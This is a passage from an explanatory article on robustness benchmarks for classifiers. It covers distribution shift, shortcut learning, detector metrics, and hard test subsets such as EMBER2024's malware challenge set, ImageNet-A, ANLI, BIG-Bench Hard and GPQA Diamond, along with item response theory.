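# Hard subsets, real-world shift and evasion in robustness benchmarks

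## What an ordinary test set shows and what it misses

A robustness benchmark is a collection of test data chosen because it differs from the data a model learned from. Most of these models are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph, a file or a passage of text and give it a label such as "tumour", "malware" or "machine-written". The test data may be examples that earlier systems got wrong, scans from a hospital not included in the training data, fakes that have circulated online, or inputs altered to evade a detector. People build these benchmarks because classifiers that score very well on ordinary test data often do much worse in use. The results can only be interpreted alongside the ordinary test score, which has a precise and rather narrow meaning.

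### What the ordinary score estimates

A developer usually gathers labelled data, shuffles it and splits it at random. Perhaps 80% of the examples train the model. The other 20% form a held-out set, which plays no part in training or in choosing between models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the assumption behind this procedure. Both parts are assumed to come from the same distribution, meaning that one mechanism generated all the examples and one procedure sampled them. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

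The test score is then an average over the *n* held-out examples. If ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, the empirical error of a model *f* is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it serves as an estimate of the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average the model would reach on an endless supply of fresh examples from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify the step from one to the other. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. For a classifier that gets 90% of 1,000 test examples right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point. Independence is the condition that wears away with use. A developer who tries many models on the same test set and keeps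 the best will report too low an error, "sometimes substantially", according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

An ordinary test score applies only to data from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the claim that a score will carry over to other data as a separate inference, which needs evidence that performance holds up across distributions. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source and procedure as a particular training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if either differs. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, objects that this boundary is arbitrary, because everything outside the training set is new to the classifier. The objection is fair if the terms describe how unusual an example looks, so it is safer to use them to describe where the data came from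 and how someone collected them.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. The joint distribution of the input *x* and label *y* factors as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons.

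Under label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. An epidemic can cause this for a program that infers an illness from symptoms. The illness causes the same cough as before, but many more of the coughing patients have it. Label shift also happens between places. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that disease prevalence can vary drastically from one clinical site to another.

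Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the correct label for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies by region across the United States. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a chest X-ray pattern that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

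A developer's options depend on the type of shift. Reweighting the training examples can correct for covariate shift if the training data included some inputs of every kind that appears later. For label shift, a developer can use the error pattern of a reasonably accurate classifier to estimate the new class frequencies without new labels. Concept shift is much harder to handle. In the extreme case, where every cat is relabelled "dog" and the pictures stay the same, unlabelled data don't reveal the change, so a test set for concept shift needs new labels.

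Real cases tend to mix the types. *Causality matters in medical imaging* describes a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men and then used in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients, so both image quality and anatomy change. Worse, the model can learn from this mixture that image quality predicts cancer.

### Shortcuts, and why a random split cannot expose them

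Image quality in that example would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version by training a small neural network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape.

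A random split could not have revealed this, because shuffling puts the same correlation into both the training and test data. If two rules give the same answer on every input the source can produce, they have the same expected error on that source, and more test pictures will not separate them. In practice correlations are looser, but average accuracy hides a classifier's reliance on them almost as well. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand. A classifier that looks only at the ground still scores 95%, because the exceptions make up only 5% of the test set. Breaking down the results by background would reveal the fault, but only someone who already suspected the background would know to do this.

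Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company took blood samples from patients and from healthy university students, so a model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age and alcohol consumption. The same chapter has an anecdote about a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was trained on images from a game engine. It worked very well on test images from that engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

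A model can rely on a shortcut even when the proper feature is good enough by itself. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in two classes that the digits alone sufficed to separate perfectly. Each input also contained one extra number, a stand-in for background colour. The experiment varied how often this number agreed with the label in training, then reversed the relation at test time. Accuracy on the reversed data fell steadily as the training correlation grew. Ordinary training, which only minimises average error, can therefore produce this fault even when the task is easy and the images are unambiguous.

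The pneumonia classifier's flaw showed up when it was tested on hospitals it had never seen, which suggests splitting data by domain. A domain is one identifiable source, such as a hospital, a camera, a year or an image generator. If a developer pools scans from five hospitals and splits them at random, all five appear in both the training and test sets, and the score estimates how well the model will do on new scans from those five. Holding out one hospital entirely gives evidence about how the model would do at a sixth. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this case, in which the training and test domains don't overlap, from the milder one in which the test domains are all known from training and only their proportions change.

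Testing on held-out domains can estimate error on new domains less precisely than the number of examples suggests. Ten thousand scans from one held-out hospital measure the error at that hospital precisely, but they are a sample of only one hospital. A held-out domain also does not reveal a shortcut that still works there. A model that recognizes cows by the grass around them can do well on photographs from another farm, because those cows also stand on grass.

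### Four reasons to reserve special test data

Current methods make almost no errors on many older benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. This may mean the task is solved, at least for digits of that kind.

A test set may also fail to distinguish the leading models, even when their scores are far from perfect. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" only when the top models are statistically alike and also close to the ceiling. If the models are alike but may be far from the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. For each of 60 text benchmarks for language models, the researchers divided the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by the standard error of that gap. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²),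 which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends on a choice in the formula. To keep very large test sets from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of test examples with its square root. For scores of 95% and 93% on 10,000 examples, this makes the gap about 0.6 standard errors and the index about 0.70, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000, the gap is about six standard errors, which clearly separates the models. When the researchers switched to the full size, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a saturated benchmark from one on which progress has stalled. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore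 better supported than the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract. Saturation is still a practical problem, and one response is to collect the examples on which systems still fail, as the malware benchmark EMBER2024 does with files that antivirus products missed.

Deployment data will differ from the training data, and a developer often knows roughly how. It may come from a new hospital, camera or season. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a recommender that keeps offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Special test data is meant to measure the resulting drop in performance, which the ordinary score leaves out even when scores are not saturated and the top models are not closely bunched.

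Finally, opponents adapt to the classifier. Spammers who notice that a filter works write messages unlike those it was trained on. The same textbook imagines a lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords and is no more creditworthy than before. Unlike a change of season or scanner, this kind of shift is a response to the classifier, so it depends on the system being tested. A fixed collection of last year's spam therefore shows only how spammers responded to the filters in use then.

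### Scores for detectors

Many of these benchmarks test detectors, which give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is the share of positives, such as malicious files, that set off the alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. All three depend on the threshold, so researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold use metrics that summarize performance across all thresholds.

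AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes AUROC in a form that is easier to reason with, as one minus the average false positive rate (FPR) when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn.

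PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level equals the prevalence, the share of positives in the data, so a random detector gets 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 on a set with one positive in a thousand. PR AUC values from sets with different prevalence are therefore not comparable. A classifier's PR AUC can also be far below its AUROC. In a simulation with rare positives in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision, which is closely related to PR AUC, of 0.32.

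McDermott and colleagues dispute the common view that PR AUC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They prove that fixing any one misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises PR AUC more if the pair is near the top. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on the use. A team that can follow up only a few alarms cares about the top of the ranking, while a screening programme in which a missed case is the more serious error should care about positives with low scores, however rare positives are. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when they come from small samples with few positives, as *Resolving power* (2023) notes.

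The remaining option is to fix the false positive rate (FPR) at a tolerable level, say 1%, and report the TPR there. This can differ greatly from the AUROC. If a detector scores 2% of harmless files above every malicious one and the other 98% below, its AUROC is 0.98, but it catches nothing at 1% FPR. The data used to choose the threshold also matter. Spratling criticises the practice, common in tests with unknown classes, of using a separate threshold for each test set, since a deployed system has to use a single threshold.

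Even a good TPR at a low FPR does not show how far to trust an alarm. With prevalence π,

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

Here is a detector with 90% TPR at 1% FPR, applied to 100,000 cases:

| Prevalence | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |

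The detector and its TPR, FPR and AUROC are the same in every row. Only the prevalence changes, which makes this pure label shift. Precision would be about 99% on a balanced test set, but if one case in a thousand were positive, eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct at that prevalence, with the TPR still at 90%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.09%. Rates that low are hard to measure, because a test set with 10,000 negatives would produce about nine false alarms, and one with 1,000 would probably produce one or none.

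## Hard subsets chosen by what existing systems get wrong

A hard subset is a set of test examples selected because they are difficult for people or for existing systems. One kind contains examples that existing systems still get wrong. The reference system is the model or product whose failures are used to choose them. A low score on such a set may mean that the examples are hard for any system. It may also result from a lower share of positives, wrong labels, or a resemblance between the tested model and the reference system.

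### Malware that every antivirus product missed

The original EMBER is a public dataset from 2018 for training and testing malware detectors. Its baseline classifier had an AUROC of 0.99911, which left researchers little room to show that a new technique was better, according to *EMBER2024* (2025), a blog post by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped build the dataset's successor. The successor, also called EMBER2024, adds a "challenge set" of malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to recognise.

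For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) took files from VirusTotal, which scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. For each day between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024, they picked files that VirusTotal had received for the first time and saved the scan results within 24 hours. They looked up each file again at least 90 days later, because antivirus companies keep updating their products. A file counted as malicious if at least five products with no known ties to one another, such as a shared scanning engine, flagged it in the latest scan. It counted as benign if no product flagged it at least 30 days after submission. They discarded files that met neither condition.

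The training set has 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks, and the test set has 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks. Half of the files in each set are malicious. The challenge set has another 6,315 files from all 64 weeks. No product flagged these files when they were first submitted, but all later met the rule for malicious files.

Joyce and colleagues trained a baseline classifier with LightGBM, a standard program for building large collections of decision trees, using numerical features extracted from each file without running it. The classifier detected 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% FPR. The challenge set contains only malware, so the researchers added the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set. They separately tested the classifier on new malware families (groups of related malicious programs) by combining the same benign files with 2,709 malicious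 test files from 75 families absent from the training data.

| Malicious files in the test | Number | Prevalence | AUROC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.8992 |

### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

Part of the fall in PR AUC from 0.9971 to 0.5722 would have happened with ordinary malware too, because prevalence is lower in the challenge test. But prevalence can't explain most of the fall. Malicious files are even rarer in the new-family test, at 0.9%, and the PR AUC there is 0.8992. If the challenge files were as easy to detect as the new-family files, their higher prevalence would have put the PR AUC above 0.8992. So prevalence accounts for less than 0.10 of the 0.42 fall, provided that malware from new families is at least as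 hard to detect as familiar malware. This is likely but not certain. Joyce and colleagues could name a file's family only when the antivirus results held enough information, so the new-family files may be ones that antivirus products recognise fairly easily.

The same reasoning weakens Joyce and colleagues' conclusion that performance "clearly degrades" on new families. The ordinary score they start from is for a balanced test set, so some or all of the drop to 0.8992 could come from a change in prevalence. An AUROC for the new families would help to settle this.

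AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is better evidence that the challenge files are harder. On average, about 0.3% of the benign files, or some 940, scored above a given malicious file from the ordinary test set. For a challenge file, the average was 4.6%, or nearly 13,900. (The 0.3% comes from an ordinary AUROC of 0.9969. The paper's text gives 0.9949, which would make the increase ninefold instead of fifteenfold.) Joyce and colleagues say that AUROC does not reflect the model's performance accurately here because the classes are so unbalanced. They are right about judging how many alarms an analyst could trust, but the imbalance doesn't distort a comparison of how difficult two sets of malware are.

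Their comparison of file formats is harder to interpret. They call Android apps and 64-bit Windows programs particularly difficult because classifiers trained on those formats alone had PR AUCs of 0.2374 and 0.4651 on the challenge files, against 0.8539 for .NET programs. PR AUC depends on prevalence, which ranges from about 1.1% for Android to 2.6% for .NET in these tests. The choice of classifier matters even more. The general classifier, trained on all formats, reached a PR AUC of 0.7644 on the same Android files, although its AUROC was lower than the Android-only classifier's (0.8700 against 0.9101). It must have ranked many of the Android challenge files at the very top and others far down. With only 256 of these files, the results are weak evidence that Android malware is harder to detect in general.

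### Overlap with the training data, and malware nobody caught

The ordinary test files all come from after the training period, but most of the challenge files do not. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) counted 4,868 Windows files in the challenge set, of which only 605 reached VirusTotal after the last training file. The other 88% date from the same year as the training data. A good score shows mainly that a detector can recognise evasive malware from the period it was trained on, which is presumably easier than recognising later evasive malware.

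Near-copies are a related problem, since malware often circulates in many slightly different versions. Joyce and colleagues used TLSH, a fingerprint that is similar for similar files, to find near-copies of each challenge file. They kept these out of the training and test sets, but only if they came from the same week. A variant that appeared two weeks later could still enter the training data labelled "malicious".

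Near-copies can be very common. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) grouped the 57,293 files of another malware collection, BODMAS, by their executable code and kept one file from each group, which left 11,562 files, a reduction of 79.8%. They also cite an experiment in which near-copies inflated a model's score at labelling malware behaviour by up to 35.6 points. Neither figure is about EMBER2024, but both suggest that a same-week check is insufficient.

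Overlap in time and near-copies would both make the baseline look better than it should, so they don't weaken the finding that the challenge files are hard. They could distort a comparison of two new detectors, because a detector that memorises its training files would gain more from near-copies. Ranking detectors on the 605 later files would avoid the overlap in time, but Raff and Kapoor used those files only to test whether models can work out a file's age.

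A detector could learn to use file age as a shortcut. The benign files in the challenge test all come from the last 12 weeks, while most of the malware is older. Age was little help in training the baseline, because every training week contained equal numbers of malicious and benign files, but it would help a detector tuned on the challenge mixture. In a pilot by Basciano and colleagues, where malware and benign files came from different collections, the year in a file's compilation timestamp separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.83.

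The challenge set excludes malware that all 70 antivirus products still missed in the later scan. The labelling rule marks these files as benign, so a detector good enough to flag them would be penalised for false alarms. Suppose that 300 of the 303,000 test files labelled benign, about one in a thousand, are really undetected malware. A detector that flagged only those 300 and half of the challenge files would be correct every time, but its measured precision would be about 91%.

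### Photographs that fool a ResNet-50

A reference system can also be a single model. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to build a hard test set called ImageNet-A. It contains unaltered photographs of objects from the categories in ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that such classifiers usually train on.

The researchers picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that a mistake between them would be a serious one. We learn more about a classifier when it calls a Persian cat a candle than when it mixes up two breeds of terrier. They downloaded pictures that users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites had tagged with these classes. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers dropped a picture if any crop was classified correctly or if either network gave the correct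 class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 pictures of each particular confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. Finally, they checked the remaining pictures by hand and kept 7,500 that were clear and showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they selected 80 of those.

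A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right, so the failures are not just accidents in the training of the two networks that did the filtering. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the researchers estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A. Many of the classifiers' mistakes looked like the shortcuts described earlier, such as associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

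The 2% accuracy applies only to pictures that passed the filter. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures passed, so a classifier that fails on almost all of ImageNet-A may still recognise most of the dragonflies on iNaturalist.

Changes to training and design raised the score in the original experiments, but not by much. A ResNet-50 first trained on about 14 million images reached 11.41%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer with a quite different internal design, scored highest, at 28.2%.

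These figures are now out of date. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model trained on 5.4 billion image-caption pairs that can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. Among models of this type, it had the best average on six robustness test sets, including ImageNet-A. In trials with smaller models, the new training recipe also gained more from increased model size than an older recipe did, and the difference was especially clear on ImageNet-A. The average combines quite different kinds of difficulty, so a high value doesn't show how many of ImageNet-A's original difficulties still cause errors.

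Collecting failures also doesn't show what they have in common, if anything. Hendrycks and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and saw no clear improvement on the other 20%, which suggests that the model has many separate faults rather than one that a few thousand examples could fix.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) check whether a model's errors share a pattern. They turn each image into a list of numbers using CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, and train a simple linear classifier to separate the images the original model got right from those it got wrong. If this second classifier also works on images it hasn't seen, the errors share some feature. In one experiment, they trained an age classifier on celebrity photographs with too many old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33%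 of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. Developers can use a pattern like this to decide what data to collect next.

### Sentences written to fool a model

Filtering can only find hard examples that already exist in some pool. The alternative is to have people write new ones while a model tries to answer them, as Nie and colleagues did in 2020 for Adversarial NLI (ANLI). The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gets about a third right. Crowdworkers wrote examples, saw at once whether the reference model labeled each one correctly, and had an incentive to write examples it got wrong.

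*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that ANLI has three rounds. The reference model was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large, a stronger language model, in the other two. Before each new round, the builders retrained the reference model on ordinary inference data and the ANLI examples collected so far. This should have made the old ways of fooling the model less effective, so the writers had to look for new ones.

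Phang and colleagues trained a range of language models on ordinary inference data and tested them on ANLI. About half performed at chance on the first round. On the second and third rounds, most performed at chance, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how hard ANLI is for a language model of 2026.

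The researchers also looked at AdversarialQA, which applies the same method to questions about a passage of text and has a separate set of questions for each of three reference models. Almost all models did clearly better than chance on it, but scores still fell as the reference model got stronger.

Any fixed hard subset will get easier as models improve. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets people keep writing examples meant to fool models. Switching to newer reference models can keep such a test difficult, but scores from different years then refer to different questions, so a change in score no longer measures progress by itself.

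The written examples also have no natural source. The error rate on ANLI depends on what the crowdworkers thought to try, whereas an error rate on photographs from one website at least applies to some of what people upload there. Nobody knows how often sentences like those in ANLI would appear in use.

### Whether the reference system gets a fair test

A reference system scores zero on a set made up of its own failures. Any other model's score depends on how many of those failures it shares, so the set can rank models in the wrong order.

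Suppose model A, the reference system, gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary items right, and the 100 it missed become the hard subset. Model B also gets 900 right, but 50 of its errors are on items that A missed, so it scores 50% on the hard subset. Model C makes 150 errors, but only 30 are on items that A missed, so it scores 70%. C is less accurate than B on ordinary items but scores higher on the hard subset because it shares fewer errors with A.

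Phang and colleagues looked for this effect with a filtering method called AFLite. It trains many weak classifiers on random portions of the data, using a reference model's internal representation of each example as input. If enough of the classifiers label an example correctly, AFLite removes it as too easy, then repeats the process. They applied this to four English-language datasets with 18 reference models, and scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

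The filtered sets were harder. On MNLI, one of the two inference datasets, most models normally scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest reference model. However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of reference model. When a model was tested on a set filtered with its own base model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. ANLI shows a similar bias. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds where it was the reference model, while most other models scored at chance.

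Chance could explain part of the reshuffling. On the inference datasets, filtering with strong reference models left all 18 models scoring between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers can move a model several places, as Phang and colleagues note. But chance can't explain the consistent penalty on the reference model, since luck would sometimes raise a model's score.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply for ImageNet-A, because models that weren't used to choose its pictures also do badly on them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from ResNet-50, scored about 2%, and even DeiT-base, which doesn't use convolutions, the basic operation in a ResNet, got more than 70% of the pictures wrong. If the filter had only picked up quirks of ResNet-50, both models should have scored close to their usual 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that hard examples for text models had not transferred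 so reliably. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, though, stronger reference models also lowered scores for nearly all the other models.

This reply shows that the examples are hard for many models, which is what matters if the aim is to find weaknesses, but it does much less to defend the ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from their scores that better architectures are a promising route to robustness. ResNet-152, a deeper version of the reference model ResNet-50, scored 6.1%. With a modified building block it scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base scored 28.2%. But the designs that did best are less like ResNet-50, so they would have an advantage on this set even if they were no more robust in general. Building a second version of the set with DeiT as the reference model would help separate the two explanations.

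Phang and colleagues suggest using several different reference models, and advise against measuring a set's difficulty with a model used to build it. EMBER2024 comes close to following this advice, because its baseline classifier was not used to select the challenge set's files, and the selection did not depend on a single antivirus product. But CrowdStrike says that most of the products that supplied the labels already use machine learning, so a new detector could still fail on the same kinds of files.

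### Wrong labels collect among the failures

A correct answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong, so mislabelled items are far more common among a good model's apparent failures than in the data as a whole.

Take 1,000 items with two possible labels, of which 2%, or 20, have the wrong one. A model gives the true answer 95% of the time, on mislabelled items as well as the others. On the 980 correctly labelled items it makes 49 genuine errors. On the 20 mislabelled items it gives the true answer 19 times, and each of these counts against it. It has 68 apparent failures, and 19 of them, or 28%, are label errors. The share grows as the model improves:

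| Accuracy of the reference model | Genuine errors | Label errors among its failures | Share of failures that are label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 18 | 16% |
| 95% | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% |

A perfect model would score only 72% on the hard subset from the 95% model, and 33% on the one from the 99% model. Using several reference models can make this worse. If the subset keeps only items on which two models both disagree with the label, and the models are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently, about 88% of the selected items would be label errors. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but anyone who pools reference systems to make a fairer test should expect some increase in the share of label errors.

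The calculation assumes that wrong labels fall at random, but people disagree more about difficult items. Five crowdworkers labelled each example in the two inference datasets, and at least three had to agree. Phang and colleagues found that the crowdworkers agreed less on examples selected using stronger reference models. They could not tell whether these examples were ambiguous, mislabelled, or hard ones that careless people get wrong. They suggest collecting more human judgements for such items and testing whether a model predicts how people's answers are split. If three of five people answer "contradicts" and two answer "neither", marking "neither" as wrong discards the information that people disagreed.

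ImageNet-A was exposed to the same problem because its labels began as tags from website users. If a user had tagged a damselfly as a dragonfly, a ResNet-50 that correctly recognised the damselfly would have been marked wrong, and the filter would have kept the picture. The manual check was meant to catch such cases.

EMBER2024 relies on later antivirus scans instead. A harmless program can enter the challenge set if no product flags it on the first day but five flag it by mistake some weeks later, while most real malware stays out because some product flags it on the first day. Even rare mistakes of this kind could matter, because six hundred such files would be less than 0.04% of the malware in EMBER2024 but almost a tenth of the challenge set.

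Selection by failure does make wrong labels easier to find. In the example with the 95% model, someone who rechecked only the 68 apparent failures would find 19 of the 20 wrong labels. They would miss the last one because the model's answer matched the wrong label and was scored as correct.

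## Hard subsets chosen by rated difficulty

Benchmark builders can also choose hard examples by how well people do on them. Choosing examples that a particular model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage, and a rule that uses only people's answers avoids this. But people and models often have difficulty with different examples.

### Two rules that use human performance

BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 language tasks from 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues cut the collection down to 23 tasks and called the result BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), Suzgun and colleagues dropped any task that had more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline, or a scoring method other than multiple choice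 or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater.

Only the last criterion concerns difficulty, and it selects tasks partly because models did badly on them. Which tasks it selects also depends on how people prompted the models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex, an OpenAI model, had higher average accuracy on BBH when they gave it three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning before each question than when it had to answer directly. Its accuracy was nearly as high when the reasoning in the examples was deliberately illogical.

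GPQA is a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions, and other people then tried to answer them. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the same field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that meet two conditions:

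- Both experts who checked the question answered it correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. One of GPQA's creators gives this condition in a post on the website of NYU.
- At most one of three non-experts answered it correctly, as Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) explains.

The 65% expert score comes from the larger collection, though it is often quoted as the score on Diamond, for instance in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The experts who checked the questions did better on Diamond, because the first condition removed many of the questions they got wrong. Since their answers helped select the questions, a fair human baseline would need new experts.

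Three non-experts are also a small sample. A question that half of all skilled non-experts could answer would still have a 50% chance of meeting the second condition, and one that three quarters could answer would have about a 16% chance. Some questions are therefore in Diamond by luck, and a new group of non-experts would probably score higher on Diamond than the original group did.

### Item response theory

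These rules divide questions into hard ones and the rest. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, places them on a scale instead. It starts from a table of which test-takers got which items right, and estimates an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty β for each item. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, the probability that test-taker *j* gets item *i* right is

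P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1, a 73% chance for one of difficulty 0, and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Now suppose model A has ability 1 and model B has ability 2:

| Item difficulty | A is right | B is right | Gap |
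|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| 1.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 5.5 | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

It takes about 31 items of difficulty 1.5 for the expected gap between the two models to reach two standard errors, and about 470 of the very easy or very hard items. This is because the chance of a right answer, P, rises with ability at a rate of P(1 − P). That rate is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, and close to zero when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. A hard subset is therefore efficient for comparing strong models but gives little information about weak ones. It also stops being efficient once the strong models improve enough to answer nearly every item correctly.

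The one-parameter formula lets the chance of success fall to zero, although anyone can get about a quarter of GPQA right by guessing. More elaborate versions add parameters for guessing, for how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers, and for an upper limit on success. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tried several of these versions on the answers of thousands of language models. With four parameters per question, questions that no model had answered correctly landed near the middle of the difficulty scale, because the extra parameters could account for the failures without a high difficulty rating. The researchers therefore went back to the one-parameter version.

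Difficulty estimates from a random quarter of the models put the questions in almost the same order as estimates from all the models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. Two newer models that were not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions rated harder.

Human ratings ranked the questions quite differently. Kordi and colleagues compared the IRT difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems. In MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, questions with longer answers were slightly easier (a correlation of −0.28). A third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of its dataset for models,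 and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

Wrong labels could also produce high difficulty estimates. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest tenth of each dataset and found no sign of systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of that tenth.

### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Hard questions are expensive to label, and their labels are less reliable, so it would be useful if a model could learn from easy examples and still do well on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

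Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported that it works well. They used four question sets, including GSM8K and the school science questions of ARC, and split each into easy and hard parts by human measures such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. In the main experiments they gave Llama-2-70B eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, either all easy or all hard, and tested it on hard questions only. They summarised the outcome as the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

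SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

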